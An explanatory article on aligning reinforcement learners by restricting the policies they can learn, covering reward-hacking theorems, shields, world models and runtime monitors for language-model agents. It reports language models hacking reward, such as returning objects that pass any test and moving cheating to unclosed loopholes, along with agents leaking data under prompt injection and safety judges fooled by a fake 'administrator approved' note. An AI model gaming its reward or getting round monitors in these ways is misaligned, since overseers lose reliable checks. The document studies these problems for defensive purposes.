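# Restricting which policies a reinforcement learner can acquire as an alignment strategy

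## What it means to restrict the policies a learner can acquire

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error which actions earn a high numerical reward. Engineers have used it to build game-playing programs, robot controllers and driving systems. It is now also central to the later stages of training large language models (Chen, Chi and colleagues, *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Designers express what they want through the reward, but rarely perfectly. Most research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their designers intend, tries to improve the objective. Another approach accepts an imperfect reward and limits what the system can learn to do.

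### States, actions, policies and returns

The standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step the learner is in some state, takes an action and receives a reward, which is a single number. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. For a delivery robot in a hospital, the state might be its position and whether it still carries its parcel, and the actions might be to go forward, turn or open a door. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Nobody needs to write this rule out; in a language model, for example, the network is the policy, the state is the text so far, and the action is the next piece of text.

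An episode is one run of the task from start to finish, and its return is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards usually counting for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the first reward. Chen and colleagues call 1/(1 − γ) the effective horizon because it reflects how far ahead rewards still matter. A reward loses half its weight in about seven steps at γ = 0.9, and in about seventy at γ = 0.99. Training searches for a policy with a high expected return.

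The visit count of a state and action is how often, in discounted expectation, the policy takes that action in that state. A visit at the first step counts 1, a visit at the second counts γ, a visit at the third counts γ², and so on. The expected return is the sum, over all state–action pairs, of the reward times the visit count. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) writes this as J(π) = Σ R(s,a) F(s,a), where π is the policy, R the reward and F the visit count. Two policies with the same visit counts therefore have the same expected return, whatever the reward.

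### Proxy reward and true reward

Suppose the robot's shortest way to the ward leads through a room where a patient is asleep. The parcel arrives on the third step if the robot goes through the room, and on the sixth if it takes the corridor. The designers set a reward of 10 for a delivery and a discount factor of 0.9, but forget to penalise disturbing the patient. The shortcut then earns 10 × 0.9² = 8.1 and the corridor 10 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 5.9, so training favours the shortcut. If the designers had included a penalty of 5 for entering the room, which happens on the first step, the shortcut would have earned only 3.1.

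The proxy reward is the one used in training, and the true reward is the one that would express what the designers want. Skalse and colleagues call the pair hackable if some change of policy raises the return under the proxy and lowers it under the true reward. It is hard to tell by inspection which omissions from a proxy make the pair hackable. In one of their examples, a household robot has three rooms to clean, each worth one point under the true reward. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen never reverses the true order of two policies. But a proxy that rewards only the attic ranks a robot that cleans just the attic above one that cleans the other two rooms, which reverses their true order.

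The same gap appears in language models. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained a coding model on programming problems, with an incomplete set of tests as the proxy and a complete set as the true measure. The proxy pass rate rose to 0.86. The true pass rate peaked at 0.49 around step 100, then fell to 0.12 as the model began using tricks such as returning an object that counts as equal to any expected answer.

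Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested four language models on small grid puzzles with a second, hidden score for safety. In puzzles where the shorter path crossed a hazard, all four models favoured that path. GPT-5-mini averaged 28.1 on the reward it could observe and 13.4 on the hidden score, out of about 40. The prompts explained neither the goal nor the hazard, so some of that gap may exist because the models didn't know the rules. But the gap widened when Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller models directly on the observed reward.

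Skalse and colleagues prove that when every policy is available, any informative proxy reward can be hacked unless it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. They conclude that designers must limit the set of possible policies, control the optimisation, or look for methods that do not optimise a reward.

### Three strengths of restriction

The policy set is all the policies a learner could end up with under a given restriction. Without any restriction, it contains every possible mapping from states to action probabilities, including the shortcut. Ruling out the shortcut can mean that the robot cannot execute it, that the robot cannot represent it, or that training is unlikely to produce it.

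A restriction can be applied when actions are executed. For example, an electronic interlock between a robot's controller and its wheels can change the command "enter" to "wait" at one door. This keeps the robot out of the room, but its controller may still learn to choose "enter". Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, distinguish the policy the learner chooses from the policy that is executed, and prove that some common algorithms do not account for the difference. Q-learning, the best-known of these, keeps an estimate of the return for every action in every state. It moves each estimate towards the reward received plus the discounted estimate for the best next action. "Best" here ranges over all actions, including any that the interlock would replace, so the estimates settle on the values they would have without the interlock.

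Suppose the robot has some experience of the room, perhaps from before the interlock was installed. It will go to the door, choose "enter" because 8.1 is higher than 5.9, wait, and choose "enter" again. Its learned policy is still to take the shortcut, and it will do so if the interlock fails. Other algorithms evaluate a policy only by the return it actually produces. They adapt to the interlock, but they may learn either to take the corridor or to defeat the interlock.

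Suppose instead that the controller has no interlock but can only pick one of three corridor routes from a list. No setting of its parameters produces the shortcut, and no broken part can make it available. The mathematical form of a policy often imposes limits like this unintentionally. *Expressivity and Statistical Trade-offs in Diffusion Policy Learning* (2026) gives the example of log-concave distributions, which have a single peak and so cannot represent a distribution of choices with several peaks. A vehicle with such a policy could not divide its choices between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right without also giving some probability to the middle. Such limits can exclude good policies as well as bad ones. They also depend on the accuracy of the description used to design them. If the hospital moves the patient's bed into the second corridor, the list still permits that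 route.

The third possibility leaves the shortcut both executable and representable, and relies on training to settle on a different policy. Bhandari and Russo (2019), in *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods*, give a small example of how training can miss a policy that the learner can represent. There are two states, left and right. Staying on the left incurs a penalty of 1 per step, staying on the right incurs none, and changing sides incurs a penalty of 2. The policy has one adjustable number, θ, which is the probability of choosing "right" in either state. Setting θ = 1 gives the best possible policy. But gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts θ in the direction that lowers the expected penalty, converges to θ = 0 if it starts near 0.

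DeWeese and Qu (2026), in *Revisiting Policy Gradients for Restricted Policy Classes*, trace the failure to a gradient that reflects only single departures from the current policy. Near θ = 0, two departures in a row are so improbable that they drop out of the gradient. With γ = 0.8, a learner that starts on the left and always chooses "left" incurs a total penalty of 5. Choosing "right" once and then going back to "left" raises the total to 2 + 0.8 × 2 + 0.64 × 5 = 6.8. DeWeese and Qu propose evaluating the same change over several consecutive steps. In this example, it takes four consecutive choices of "right" to bring the total below 5, to about 4.5.

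In that example, training missed the good policy. The same kind of trap could keep a learner away from a bad policy, but that protection would depend on the starting point and the optimiser, and a better optimiser would remove it. The trap can just as well keep the learner away from the safe policy. Çağatan and Zhao found that their trained models, which ranged from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, locked into locally rewarding strategies before discovering safer ones.

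An observer in the corridor can't tell the three robots apart, since none of them enters the room. They behave differently when the interlock breaks, the floor plan changes, or training resumes with a stronger method. An agent may even behave well because it misunderstands its situation. One of Çağatan and Zhao's puzzles tests whether an agent resists interruption, and a Qwen3 model got a near-perfect hidden score on it because it mistook the interruption tile for an item to collect and walked into it.

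### Where a restriction can act

Designers can intervene at five places:

- Executed actions: a component between the learner and the world, such as a shield, checks each chosen action and replaces those that could break a stated rule.
- The optimisation problem: designers cap expected costs or keep the learner close to a trusted policy, which, according to *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024), gives up the optimal policies in a reasonable attempt to avoid catastrophic ones.
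- The planning horizon: designers shorten the stretch of future that counts towards the return, so that a plan with a distant payoff gains nothing in training.
- The architecture or prior: the form of the network and the built-in leanings of training make some policies impossible and others improbable, though *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) warns that such leanings might favour a simple power-seeking policy over a better one.
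- The training data and gradient updates: designers choose what experience the learner gets and in which directions its parameters may move, as in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025), where each safety update keeps to directions that leave general abilities intact.

Where a restriction is applied does not determine how strong it is. A change to the architecture may make a policy impossible to represent or only unlikely to be learned, while a penalty for distance from a trusted policy usually just makes it unlikely.

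### What a restriction has to achieve

The value of restricting a learner's policies depends on whether designers can exclude the unwanted ones without already knowing the full true reward, and whether the restriction still holds when the learner is capable.

If designers needed complete knowledge of the true reward to state the exclusion, they could train on that reward directly and would not need the restriction. For the robot, a rule about the door does not cover a route through the adjoining bathroom, which may wake the same patient. *Nearest unblocked strategy* argues that this problem will recur whenever three conditions hold: the system searches for whatever achieves its goal, the domain is too rich for anyone to list all the close substitutes for a forbidden act, and the system lacks a full account of what people value. In noughts and crosses, one rule is enough to forbid the centre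 square. But the word "poisonous" covers an enormously complicated region in the space of molecules, so someone who forbids one poison at a time will keep finding others.

The essay therefore recommends a list of approved strategies over a list of forbidden ones. The three corridor routes are such a list. To draw it up, the designers only had to know that those routes were harmless, not how much a disturbed night matters to a patient. The drawback is that the robot will never find a fourth route that is equally harmless and faster. In the discussion of a related post, *nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, one participant is less worried about forbidding strategies, because the people who patch present-day chatbots know them well enough to write fairly general patches. That may be true where they can foresee most of what the system will try, which becomes harder as the system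 becomes more capable.

The coding experiment by Beigi and colleagues suggests that an exclusion may not last. Their model had three known ways to cheat the tests. In runs where the researchers closed two of them at about step 180 of training, cheating moved to the third, which then accounted for 85 to 91 per cent of all cheating in each run. In another run, they replaced the flawed tests with the complete ones, and the share of cheating solutions fell from 40 to 6 per cent within 20 steps and then to 3 per cent. After 80 steps they brought the flawed tests back, and cheating reached a sustained rate of 25 per cent in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

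Some of that speed may be ordinary coding skill, since the earlier count began before any of this training. The experiment also covers only one kind of task, with tricks the researchers knew in advance. But the researchers also questioned the model about a fixed set of cheating solutions during the honest period. The model recognised in about 73 per cent of cases, nearly the same share as before the switch, that the solution was wrong, that the flawed tests would accept it, and why. The complete tests had changed the model's behaviour but left its knowledge of the tricks intact, much as the interlock keeps the robot out of the room without changing what it has learned to choose at the door.

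## What a restriction can do that a better reward cannot

One remedy for a proxy reward that produces bad behaviour is to write a better one. Skalse and colleagues worked out how good a proxy must be to guarantee that no amount of training on it could do harm. The standard depends on which policies the learner can choose from, and it is almost impossible to meet unless those policies are restricted.

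### Why almost every proxy is hackable

Formally, a proxy and a true reward are hackable on a policy set if it contains two policies, π and π′, with

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

Such a pair of policies is an inversion. Ties do not count, so two policies with equal proxy returns are not an inversion even if their true returns differ.

Two kinds of proxy are unhackable for uninteresting reasons. A trivial proxy gives every policy in the set the same return, so the learner can't learn anything from it. An equivalent proxy ranks the policies in the same order as the true reward, so it is about as hard to find as the true reward. Skalse and colleagues asked whether any useful unhackable proxies are neither trivial nor equivalent.

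Their answer comes from the geometry of visit counts. Each state–action pair has its own axis, and each policy is the point whose coordinates are its visit counts. Expected return is the sum of rewards times visit counts, so it is linear in these coordinates. A policy halfway between two others therefore has a return halfway between theirs, and all the points with a given return lie on a flat surface. A reward defines a direction in this space, and the return measures how far a policy lies in that direction.

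A walker in an open field has distance north as the true reward and distance north-east as the proxy. Many steps increase both, but a step east-south-east increases the proxy and decreases the true reward, which is an inversion. Such a step exists whenever the two directions differ. A walker confined to a road that runs due north can never take one.

Theorem 1 of Skalse and colleagues is the general result that if a policy set contains an open set, any two rewards that are non-trivial and unhackable on the policy set must rank its policies identically. Roughly, a set is open if, for each policy in it, the set also contains every policy with similar enough action probabilities. The policies that give every action a nonzero probability in every state form an open set.

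The argument is simplest when the learner may toss a weighted coin at the start of an episode to choose which of two policies to follow. If the proxy and true rewards are unhackable, one policy is best under both and another is worst under both. Any third policy has the same proxy return as a mixture of these two that follows the best one with probability α, and the same true return as a mixture that follows it with probability β. If α and β differ, a mixture with a probability halfway between them has a higher return than the third policy under one reward and a lower return under the other. Unhackability rules this out, so α = β for every policy, and both rewards give the same ranking of policies.

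Ordinary policies choose afresh at each step, so this shortcut is not available. Averaging the action probabilities of "always go left" and "always go right" gives a robot that dithers in the hallway, while the coin toss gives one that picks a direction and keeps to it. For ordinary policies the proof has three steps:

1. Take two policies with equal proxy returns. Shrink their distances from some policy inside the open set until both have counterparts inside it. Linearity preserves the tie.
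2. Through one counterpart, draw the surface of equal proxy return and the surface of equal true return. If the surfaces differ, there is a wedge between them where the proxy return is higher and the true return lower. The set is open, so some policy lies in the wedge and creates an inversion. In an unhackable pair, the surfaces must coincide.
3. The other counterpart lies on the same surface, so the true returns tie as well. Scaling back up, the original two policies also have equal true returns.

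The two rewards therefore have the same ties, and since there are no inversions, they have the same order throughout.

A proxy that ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does can differ from that reward in very few ways. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) lists the only changes to a reward that preserve this ranking. Designers can multiply the reward by a positive number, shift reward between the possible next states while keeping the expected amount the same, or add potential shaping. Potential shaping gives the learner a bonus for entering a state and subtracts it when the learner leaves, with discounting arranged so that the total depends only on the starting state. None of these changes would let the hospital robot's designers leave the sleeping patient out of the proxy.

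Skalse and colleagues show that inversions can also occur among the policies a competent learner might end up with. The set of policies whose return is within ε of the best contains an open set, for any ε above 0. So does the set of policies that, in every state, give some action a probability of at least δ, for any δ below 1. Theorem 1 therefore applies to both sets.

### Deleting policies from a finite set

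The household robot, with the proxy that counts only the attic, shows what a restriction can change. The robot's only decision is which set of rooms to clean, so it has eight deterministic policies. The four that include the attic have a proxy return of 1 and true returns of 1, 2, 2 and 3. The four that leave it out have a proxy return of 0 and true returns of 0, 1, 1 and 2. The only inversion is between "attic alone", with a true return of 1, and "bedroom and kitchen", with 2.

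If the designers delete "attic alone", the same proxy is unhackable on the other seven policies. A learner that maximises it now cleans at least two rooms, whereas before it might have cleaned only one. But the designers had to compare true returns to see which policy to delete, and anyone who can do that for every policy could have written down the true reward. The definition also doesn't determine which of the two policies to delete. Deleting "bedroom and kitchen" instead would also remove the only inversion, but the robot could then still clean only the attic.

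Skalse and colleagues prove (Theorem 2) that for any finite policy set and any true reward, some proxy is unhackable without being trivial or equivalent to the true reward. One way to find such a proxy is to change the true reward gradually into its negative, which reverses every ranking. Two policies must tie before their ranking flips. At the first tie, no ranking has flipped, so the reward at that point is unhackable, but the tie means it is no longer equivalent to the true reward. The path must also avoid rewards under which all the policies tie at once, because those are trivial.

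*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) points out that such a path may not exist if the policies' visit counts all lie on one line, so the theorem needs a further condition to rule this out. When the counts lie on one line, every difference in return is a multiple of the same number, so when one difference reaches zero they all do. This is always the case with only two policies. A reward can rank them one way, the other way or equal, so every unhackable proxy for them is trivial or equivalent. The paper calls the correction minor because most larger sets of policies meet the condition.

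Theorem 2 guarantees only that some suitable proxy exists. Whether a particular proxy qualifies can depend on values the designers don't know. Suppose the proxy counts rooms, while the true values are 1 for the attic and 1.5 for the bedroom. The proxy is unhackable on the eight deterministic policies if the kitchen is worth 2, but not if it is worth 3, because it then wrongly ranks the attic and bedroom together, worth 2.5, above the kitchen alone.

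Guarantees in practical work can cover as few as two policies. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) correct a flawed proxy reward by comparing runs of the trained policy with runs of a reference policy. They prove that, under assumptions that include error-free comparisons, the repaired reward is unhackable relative to those two policies once the trained policy stops changing. The trained policy is then at least as good as the reference. When they trained for longer on the repaired rewards, performance held or improved in simulated traffic and pandemic control but eventually deteriorated in a simulated insulin-dosing task.

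### What randomised choices bring back

Many learners randomise: language models usually sample their next piece of text, and trial and error needs some variation. Suppose the cleaning robot can no longer choose "attic alone" but may randomise among the other seven policies. If it tosses a fair coin between "attic and bedroom" and "clean nothing", its proxy return is 0.5 and its true return is 0.5 × 2 = 1. "Bedroom and kitchen" has a proxy return of 0 and a true return of 2, so the coin toss has the higher proxy return but the lower true return, which is an inversion. A coin toss between "all three rooms" and "clean nothing" is also inverted with "bedroom and kitchen", since its proxy return is 0.5 and its true return is 1.5. Randomising adds policies with returns between those of the deterministic policies, and some of these new policies create inversions.

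A different rule avoids this. Suppose the robot must clean the bedroom and kitchen in every run and can choose only whether to clean the attic. If it cleans the attic with probability p, its proxy return is p and its true return is 2 + p. The proxy now ranks every available policy correctly, randomised or not. To write this rule, the designers must know that the bedroom and kitchen matter, but not how much. Without the rule, and with free randomisation over all eight policies, an unhackable reward would have to get the relative worth of the three rooms exactly right. Needing less knowledge is an advantage of restricting policies over improving the reward. The drawback is that the robot will clean the kitchen even on days when nobody wants it to.

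Some infinite policy sets that contain no open set allow an inversion, and others don't. Skalse and colleagues show this with a geometric example that carries over to the robot. Suppose the robot may either clean all three rooms or randomise between "bedroom alone" and "clean nothing". The proxy gives 1 to "all three rooms" and 0 to all those mixtures, so there is no inversion. Suppose instead that it may either choose "bedroom alone" or randomise between "all three rooms" and "clean nothing". Cleaning everything one time in ten then has a proxy return of 0.1 and a true return of 0.3. "Bedroom alone" has a proxy return of 0 and a true return of 1, so the proxy ranks these two policies in the wrong order.

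Training may not end in an inversion even when one exists. Once "attic alone" is deleted, a randomising robot that fully maximises the proxy always cleans the attic and at least one other room. The inverted mixtures are dangerous only if training stops at one of them. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict. One inversion is enough to make a pair hackable, however small the difference in return and however unlikely the learner is to find it. The definition also counts policies with a low proxy return and a very high true return, such as their example of an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. Training is very unlikely to produce such an agent.

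Skalse and colleagues also say that hackability by no means guarantees hacking. They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimising hand-made flawed proxies led to hacking in five of nine settings. Theorem 1 therefore rules out a certain kind of assurance, but it reveals little about how often hacking occurs. The alternatives to plain reward maximisation that Skalse and colleagues suggest include constrained reinforcement learning, which limits expected costs, and quantilizers, which choose at random among the better options of a trusted policy.

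### Whether a shield escapes the theorem

Theorem 1, read literally, does not cover the set of policies that remain after a shield blocks the unsafe actions. Every policy in that set gives the blocked actions a probability of exactly zero, and any increase would take the policy outside the set. The set therefore contains no open set of the original problem's policies, which the theorem requires.

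But the shielded problem is still a decision problem, only with fewer actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) calls it the shielded MDP. In one design from *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017), the shield gives the learner a list of safe actions at each step and lets it follow any policy within those lists. The set of all policies in this smaller problem again contains an open set, and Theorem 1 holds however the environment responds to actions. The proxy should therefore be hackable behind the shield too, unless it is trivial there or ranks the permitted policies exactly as the true reward does.

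This is an inference from the theorem, and it depends on several conditions. The permitted actions must depend only on the current state, which must include any history the shield uses. The learner must be free to randomise among those actions. The problem must have finitely many states and actions, and the choices the shield leaves open must affect both rewards. If the shield permits only one action in every state, the learner has only one available policy, so it cannot hack the reward.

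Even if the inference holds, the shield makes the designers' task easier, because the two rewards need to agree only about permitted policies. Suppose a shield blocks every way into the patient's room, so that the forgotten penalty affects no policy the robot can execute. If that was the only omission, the proxy ranks the remaining policies correctly. But it can still rank a worse permitted route above a better one if the designers also forgot to penalise bumping into people in the corridor.

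### Wrong models of the world

Alshiekh and colleagues compute their shield in advance from the safety rules and a simplified description of the environment. Many other methods train or plan inside a world model, which predicts how the environment responds to actions. An error in the model can mislead the learner even when the reward is perfect.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the idea of an inversion to world models. A world model is exploitable if one policy has a higher return than another according to the model but a lower one in reality. The proof of Theorem 1 does not apply here, because the return is linear in the rewards but not in the transition probabilities. The paper instead compares how the two returns change with small changes in the policy. If some change raises one return and lowers the other, an inversion exists. If no such change exists anywhere in an open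 set, the two returns must rank all policies identically.

On any policy set that contains an open set, a wrong model is exploitable unless it gives all policies the same return or ranks them in their true order. The result also covers near-optimal and near-deterministic policies, and Theorem 1 is a special case of it.

Restricting the learner to a finite policy set guarantees less for world models than it does for rewards. The paper gives a counterexample to any analogue of Theorem 2. There are two states with one rewarded action in each, and three policies: one always takes the rewarded action, one never does, and one takes the same action in both states. Whatever the transition probabilities, the first policy earns the maximum, the second earns nothing, and the third falls in between, so all world models rank the policies alike. A wrong model does no harm in this example, but the example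 shows that a finite policy set does not guarantee the existence of an unexploitable model with a different ranking. The paper leaves open which finite sets would.

A positive result appears once designers tolerate small inversions. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest share of probability that the model misplaces for any action in any state. Call the model ε-exploitable if it and reality disagree about two policies by more than ε each. No such disagreement is possible, on any policy set, if the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) is at most

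H = ½ [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

With ε = 1, the maximum reward per step, and δ = 0.01, the safe horizon is 11 steps. Reducing the error to δ = 0.0001 extends it to 101. The bound is tight. In the paper's example, one action keeps the learner in a state that gives a reward of 1 per step, and the other carries a risk δ of losing that reward permanently. The wrong model swaps the two actions. At a horizon of 11 and a risk of 1 per cent, the safe action yields a total reward of 11 and the risky one 10, and the model reverses these values. Since the guarantee holds for every policy set, it depends on the short horizon and the model's accuracy, not on removing policies.

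### Sets of policies that no reward can pick out

Sometimes no reward of the usual kind expresses what the designers want. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) describes a task as a set of acceptable policies. Designers specify less this way than with a full ranking. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that such a set leaves out any order among the acceptable policies or among the rest. A reward captures the set if every acceptable policy is optimal under it and every other policy is worse.

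A reward can always pick out a single deterministic policy, except for what the policy does in states it never reaches. Skalse and colleagues do this by assigning a reward of 0 to the actions the policy takes and −1 to all others. But Markov rewards, which depend only on the current state and action, cannot pick out some sets of several policies.

An example from Abel and colleagues has two states, left and right, and two actions, A and B. The task is to use each action in exactly one state, so the policies AB (A on the left, B on the right) and BA are acceptable, and AA and BB are not. Suppose the learner alternates between the states whichever action it takes. Its return is then one amount for its choice on the left plus another for its choice on the right, so the returns of AB and BA add up to the same total as those of AA and BB. If AB and BA both have the highest possible return, AA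 and BB must have it too.

For similar reasons, no Markov reward can express the task "always move in the same direction" on a grid. In small random environments, Abel and colleagues sampled 200 sets of acceptable policies at each setting they tested, and at nearly every setting some sets had no suitable reward. The share of sets without one grew as the acceptable policies became more different from one another. These results concern deterministic policies and Markov rewards. If the state on the grid also recorded the direction of the first move, a reward could penalise any departure from it.

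Constraints can capture tasks that a single reward cannot. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) captures the same task with two limits. Each use of B counts as 1, discounted at γ = 0.9, and the expected total must be at least 2 and at most 8. If the learner starts on the left, AA scores 0 and BB scores 10, so both fail. AB scores about 4.7 and BA about 5.3, so both pass.

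Miura proves that such limits can separate any set of acceptable deterministic policies from any set of unacceptable ones, provided no policy in one set has the same visit counts as a policy in the other. Each deterministic policy sits at a corner of the region of possible visit counts, and one limit can cut off one corner, so the designers need at most one limit for each unacceptable policy. There can be an enormous number of unacceptable policies, and the designers must already know which ones they are.

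A randomised policy that tosses a fair coin to choose its action in each state also scores 5 and passes both limits, although it may use the same action in both states in any given run. Further limits of this kind cannot exclude it without also excluding AB or BA, because its visit counts lie halfway between theirs. A restriction that excludes only the randomised policy has to act on individual runs, for instance through a component that records which action the learner took on the left and blocks the same action on the right.

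## Writing a prohibition that can be enforced

A component that watches individual runs needs a rule that each run either obeys or breaks. Computer scientists have studied such rules since the 1970s, mainly to verify programs and secure computers. Their results also apply to language-model agents that send email, move money and edit medical records.

### Safety and liveness

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat a run as an infinite sequence of states and a property as the set of runs that obey some rule. A property is a safety property if every run that breaks the rule does so at an identifiable point, after which no continuation can obey it. The run up to that point is a bad prefix. "The robot never enters the patient's room" is a safety property because a run breaks the rule as soon as the robot enters, whatever happens afterward.

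A liveness property requires something to happen eventually, as in "every parcel eventually reaches its ward". It has no bad prefixes. Someone who has waited a week for a parcel can't show that the robot has broken the rule, since the robot may still deliver it.

Alpern and Schneider prove that every property combines a safety property with a liveness property. For example, "Deliver the parcel without entering the room" combines a prohibition (safety) with a task (liveness). "Safety" here is a technical term that includes some low-stakes rules, such as serving requests in the order they arrive, and excludes some vital ones, such as that a patient who calls for help eventually gets it.

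### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), asked which rules a monitor can enforce if it observes each step a program is about to take and can only stop the program. The answer is safety properties alone, for three reasons:

- The monitor observes one run, so the rule must apply to each run separately. A limit on expected cost does not, because an expectation depends on all the runs a policy might produce. The monitor can only enforce something stricter, such as the same limit on every run.
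- The monitor has no information about the future. The program might stop at any moment, so the monitor can't let a violation pass in the hope that later steps will repair it.
- The monitor must reject a bad run after a finite number of steps.

One of Schneider's examples is a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. To enforce it, a monitor only has to remember whether the program has read a file. Monitors cannot enforce some other safety properties. One is "no user waits more than ten seconds for the printer", because a monitor cannot stop time. If the limit is ten program steps instead, the monitor can stop the program before the eleventh.

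*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) extends this theory to agents whose actions cannot be undone. Its running example is an assistant that sends email and transfers money under three rules. The assistant must never email private data to anyone outside an approved list, never transfer more than a fixed sum to any recipient in one day, and never send anything after the user withdraws permission. A gate, a kind of shield, allows, blocks or replaces each proposed action before it takes effect.

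A good gate must prevent every bad prefix, whatever the agent proposes, and must never interfere with a run that obeys the rule. Suppose the gate has perfect predicates, meaning that it gets a correct answer to every question about an action that the rule depends on. Ray proves that the gate can then do both if and only if the rule is a safety property and the gate can recognise every good prefix (a partial run that has not yet broken the rule).

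The daily cap qualifies. The gate keeps a running total for each recipient and day, and a trusted clock supplies the date. If the cap is 500 and the assistant has already sent someone 450 today, the gate allows a transfer of 50 but blocks one of 60.

"Every payment is eventually confirmed" does not qualify. If the gate allows a payment, the confirmation may never come, but if it blocks the payment, it may have interfered with a run in which the confirmation would have come. Ray's general proof works the same way. For any rule that is not a safety property, some run breaks the rule even though, at every step, it could still have gone on to satisfy it. The gate must not interfere with runs that satisfy the rule, so it has to allow each step of this run, and therefore the whole run.

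A monitor that can hold a payment until the confirmation arrives can enforce the rule, but this gate has to decide at once. Designers can instead choose a stricter rule, such as "no payment before confirmation", which is a safety property. Schneider discusses another substitute, in which a seller who has taken a payment may only provide the service. This keeps the seller from moving on to other business, but the seller can still do nothing.

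The language designers use to write the rules also matters. Ray proves that if the language allows two counters that can go up and down and be tested for zero, no program can decide in general whether a set of rules forbids anything. A program can decide this for a simpler language in which counters only go up and rules compare them only with fixed numbers. This simpler language can express the transfer cap and the withdrawal of permission.

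### Rules that depend on a judge

The rule about private data is a safety property, but no perfect test exists for whether an email contains private data. In practice a judge, usually another language model, gives each action a risk score, and the gate blocks actions that score above a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false blocks but misses more violations. Ray uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result from statistics, to show that for each miss rate, the available information sets a minimum false-block rate, however that information is used.

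Suppose 1 action in 1,000 is a violation, and the judge detects 95 per cent of violations and wrongly flags 2 per cent of everything else. Out of 100,000 actions, 100 are violations. The gate stops 95 of them but also blocks 1,998 harmless actions, so fewer than one block in twenty stops a real violation.

The chance that a violation gets past the judge during a task depends on how often the agent attempts one. Suppose the judge misses 5 per cent of violations and its errors are independent. An agent that attempts a violation at each of 20 steps then has a 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64 per cent chance of getting at least one through. For an agent that slips once in 1,000 steps, the chance over 20 steps is about 0.1 per cent. A judge that is adequate for occasional accidents may therefore be inadequate for an agent that keeps trying.

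Designers can set the threshold from a sample of known violations. If a new violation comes from the same source as n known ones, its score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the n + 1 scores. A threshold at the lowest known score then misses at most 1 in n + 1 violations, so guaranteeing a miss rate of no more than 5 per cent requires at least 19 known violations. Ray tried this with 23 judges on instructions from AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests whether hidden text can hijack an agent. Each calibration sample had only about 17 violations, so the judges could meet the 5 per cent target only by blocking everything. With a target of 10 per cent, the judge Gemma-2-9B missed 1 per cent of violations but blocked 78 per cent of the harmless instructions.

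The guarantee also fails if an attacker can influence what the judge reads. Ray added to each violation a short note claiming that an administrator had approved it. At a fixed threshold, miss rates rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of eleven judges and did not clearly change for the other three. Such a note does not affect the transfer cap, which depends only on the amount, the recipient and the date.

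Designers can sometimes avoid the judge by choosing a stricter rule. The monitor in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) records which files and messages may have influenced each action. One of its rules blocks an email to an outsider if the email depends on both untrusted text and sensitive data, whatever the email contains. An agent with only a written instruction not to leak data sent secret plans to an attacker in all five trials, but never did so with the monitor. The rule also blocks harmless emails from an agent that has read both kinds of material. On AgentDojo, a policy that tracks influence in this way cut successful attacks from 14.1 to 0.9 per cent, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 83.7 to 62.5 per cent.

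### Error rates after blocking begins

Designers often measure a judge on recorded runs, which contain only what the agent proposes when nothing stops it. Ray describes two systems with identical ungated records. In both, the first action may be a violation, and if the gate allows it, the second action is always harmless. If the gate blocks the first action, one system remains harmless and the other may propose a new violation. Designers can loosen the gate after one block in the first system but not in the second, and they cannot tell from the ungated records which system they have.

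Ray also ran an agent on AgentDojo with and without a gate, for 949 episodes each. With one small judge, successful attacks fell from 45 to 4, but the gate blocked 78 per cent of all tool calls and the task success rate fell from 25 to 18 per cent. In a separate comparison on 389 matched tasks, 34 attacks succeeded only without this gate and 5 succeeded only with it. With another judge, which blocked far less, the figures were 29 and 22. Ray concludes that blocking one action can lead the agent into a different attack. But some of the attacks that succeeded only with a gate may be due to chance, because even without a gate, the number of successful attacks on these tasks differed between the main experiment (45) and the repeat (38).

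Blocking can also improve what an agent does next. Palumbo and colleagues built a monitor that tells the agent why an action was blocked, so the agent can try something else. With the monitor, the average success rate of three models on simulated airline customer service rose from 74.7 to 81.5 per cent. But the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) warns that blocking each unsafe action does not ensure the task ends safely. For example, an agent stopped after cancelling one flight and before booking another leaves the customer without a flight.

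### Translating written rules

People usually write rules in ordinary language, if they write them at all. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 benchmarks for the safety and security of agents and found that 61 per cent stated no requirements and another 24 per cent gave only goals, such as refusing "anything unsafe". The paper also examined detailed rules for three benchmarks and judged that program code could enforce 93 of the 126 that applied. Almost all of the 93 needed only simple checks, such as whether a ticket belongs to the user who wants to cancel it. The other 33 concerned tone, made-up information, the order of steps in a conversation, or common sense.

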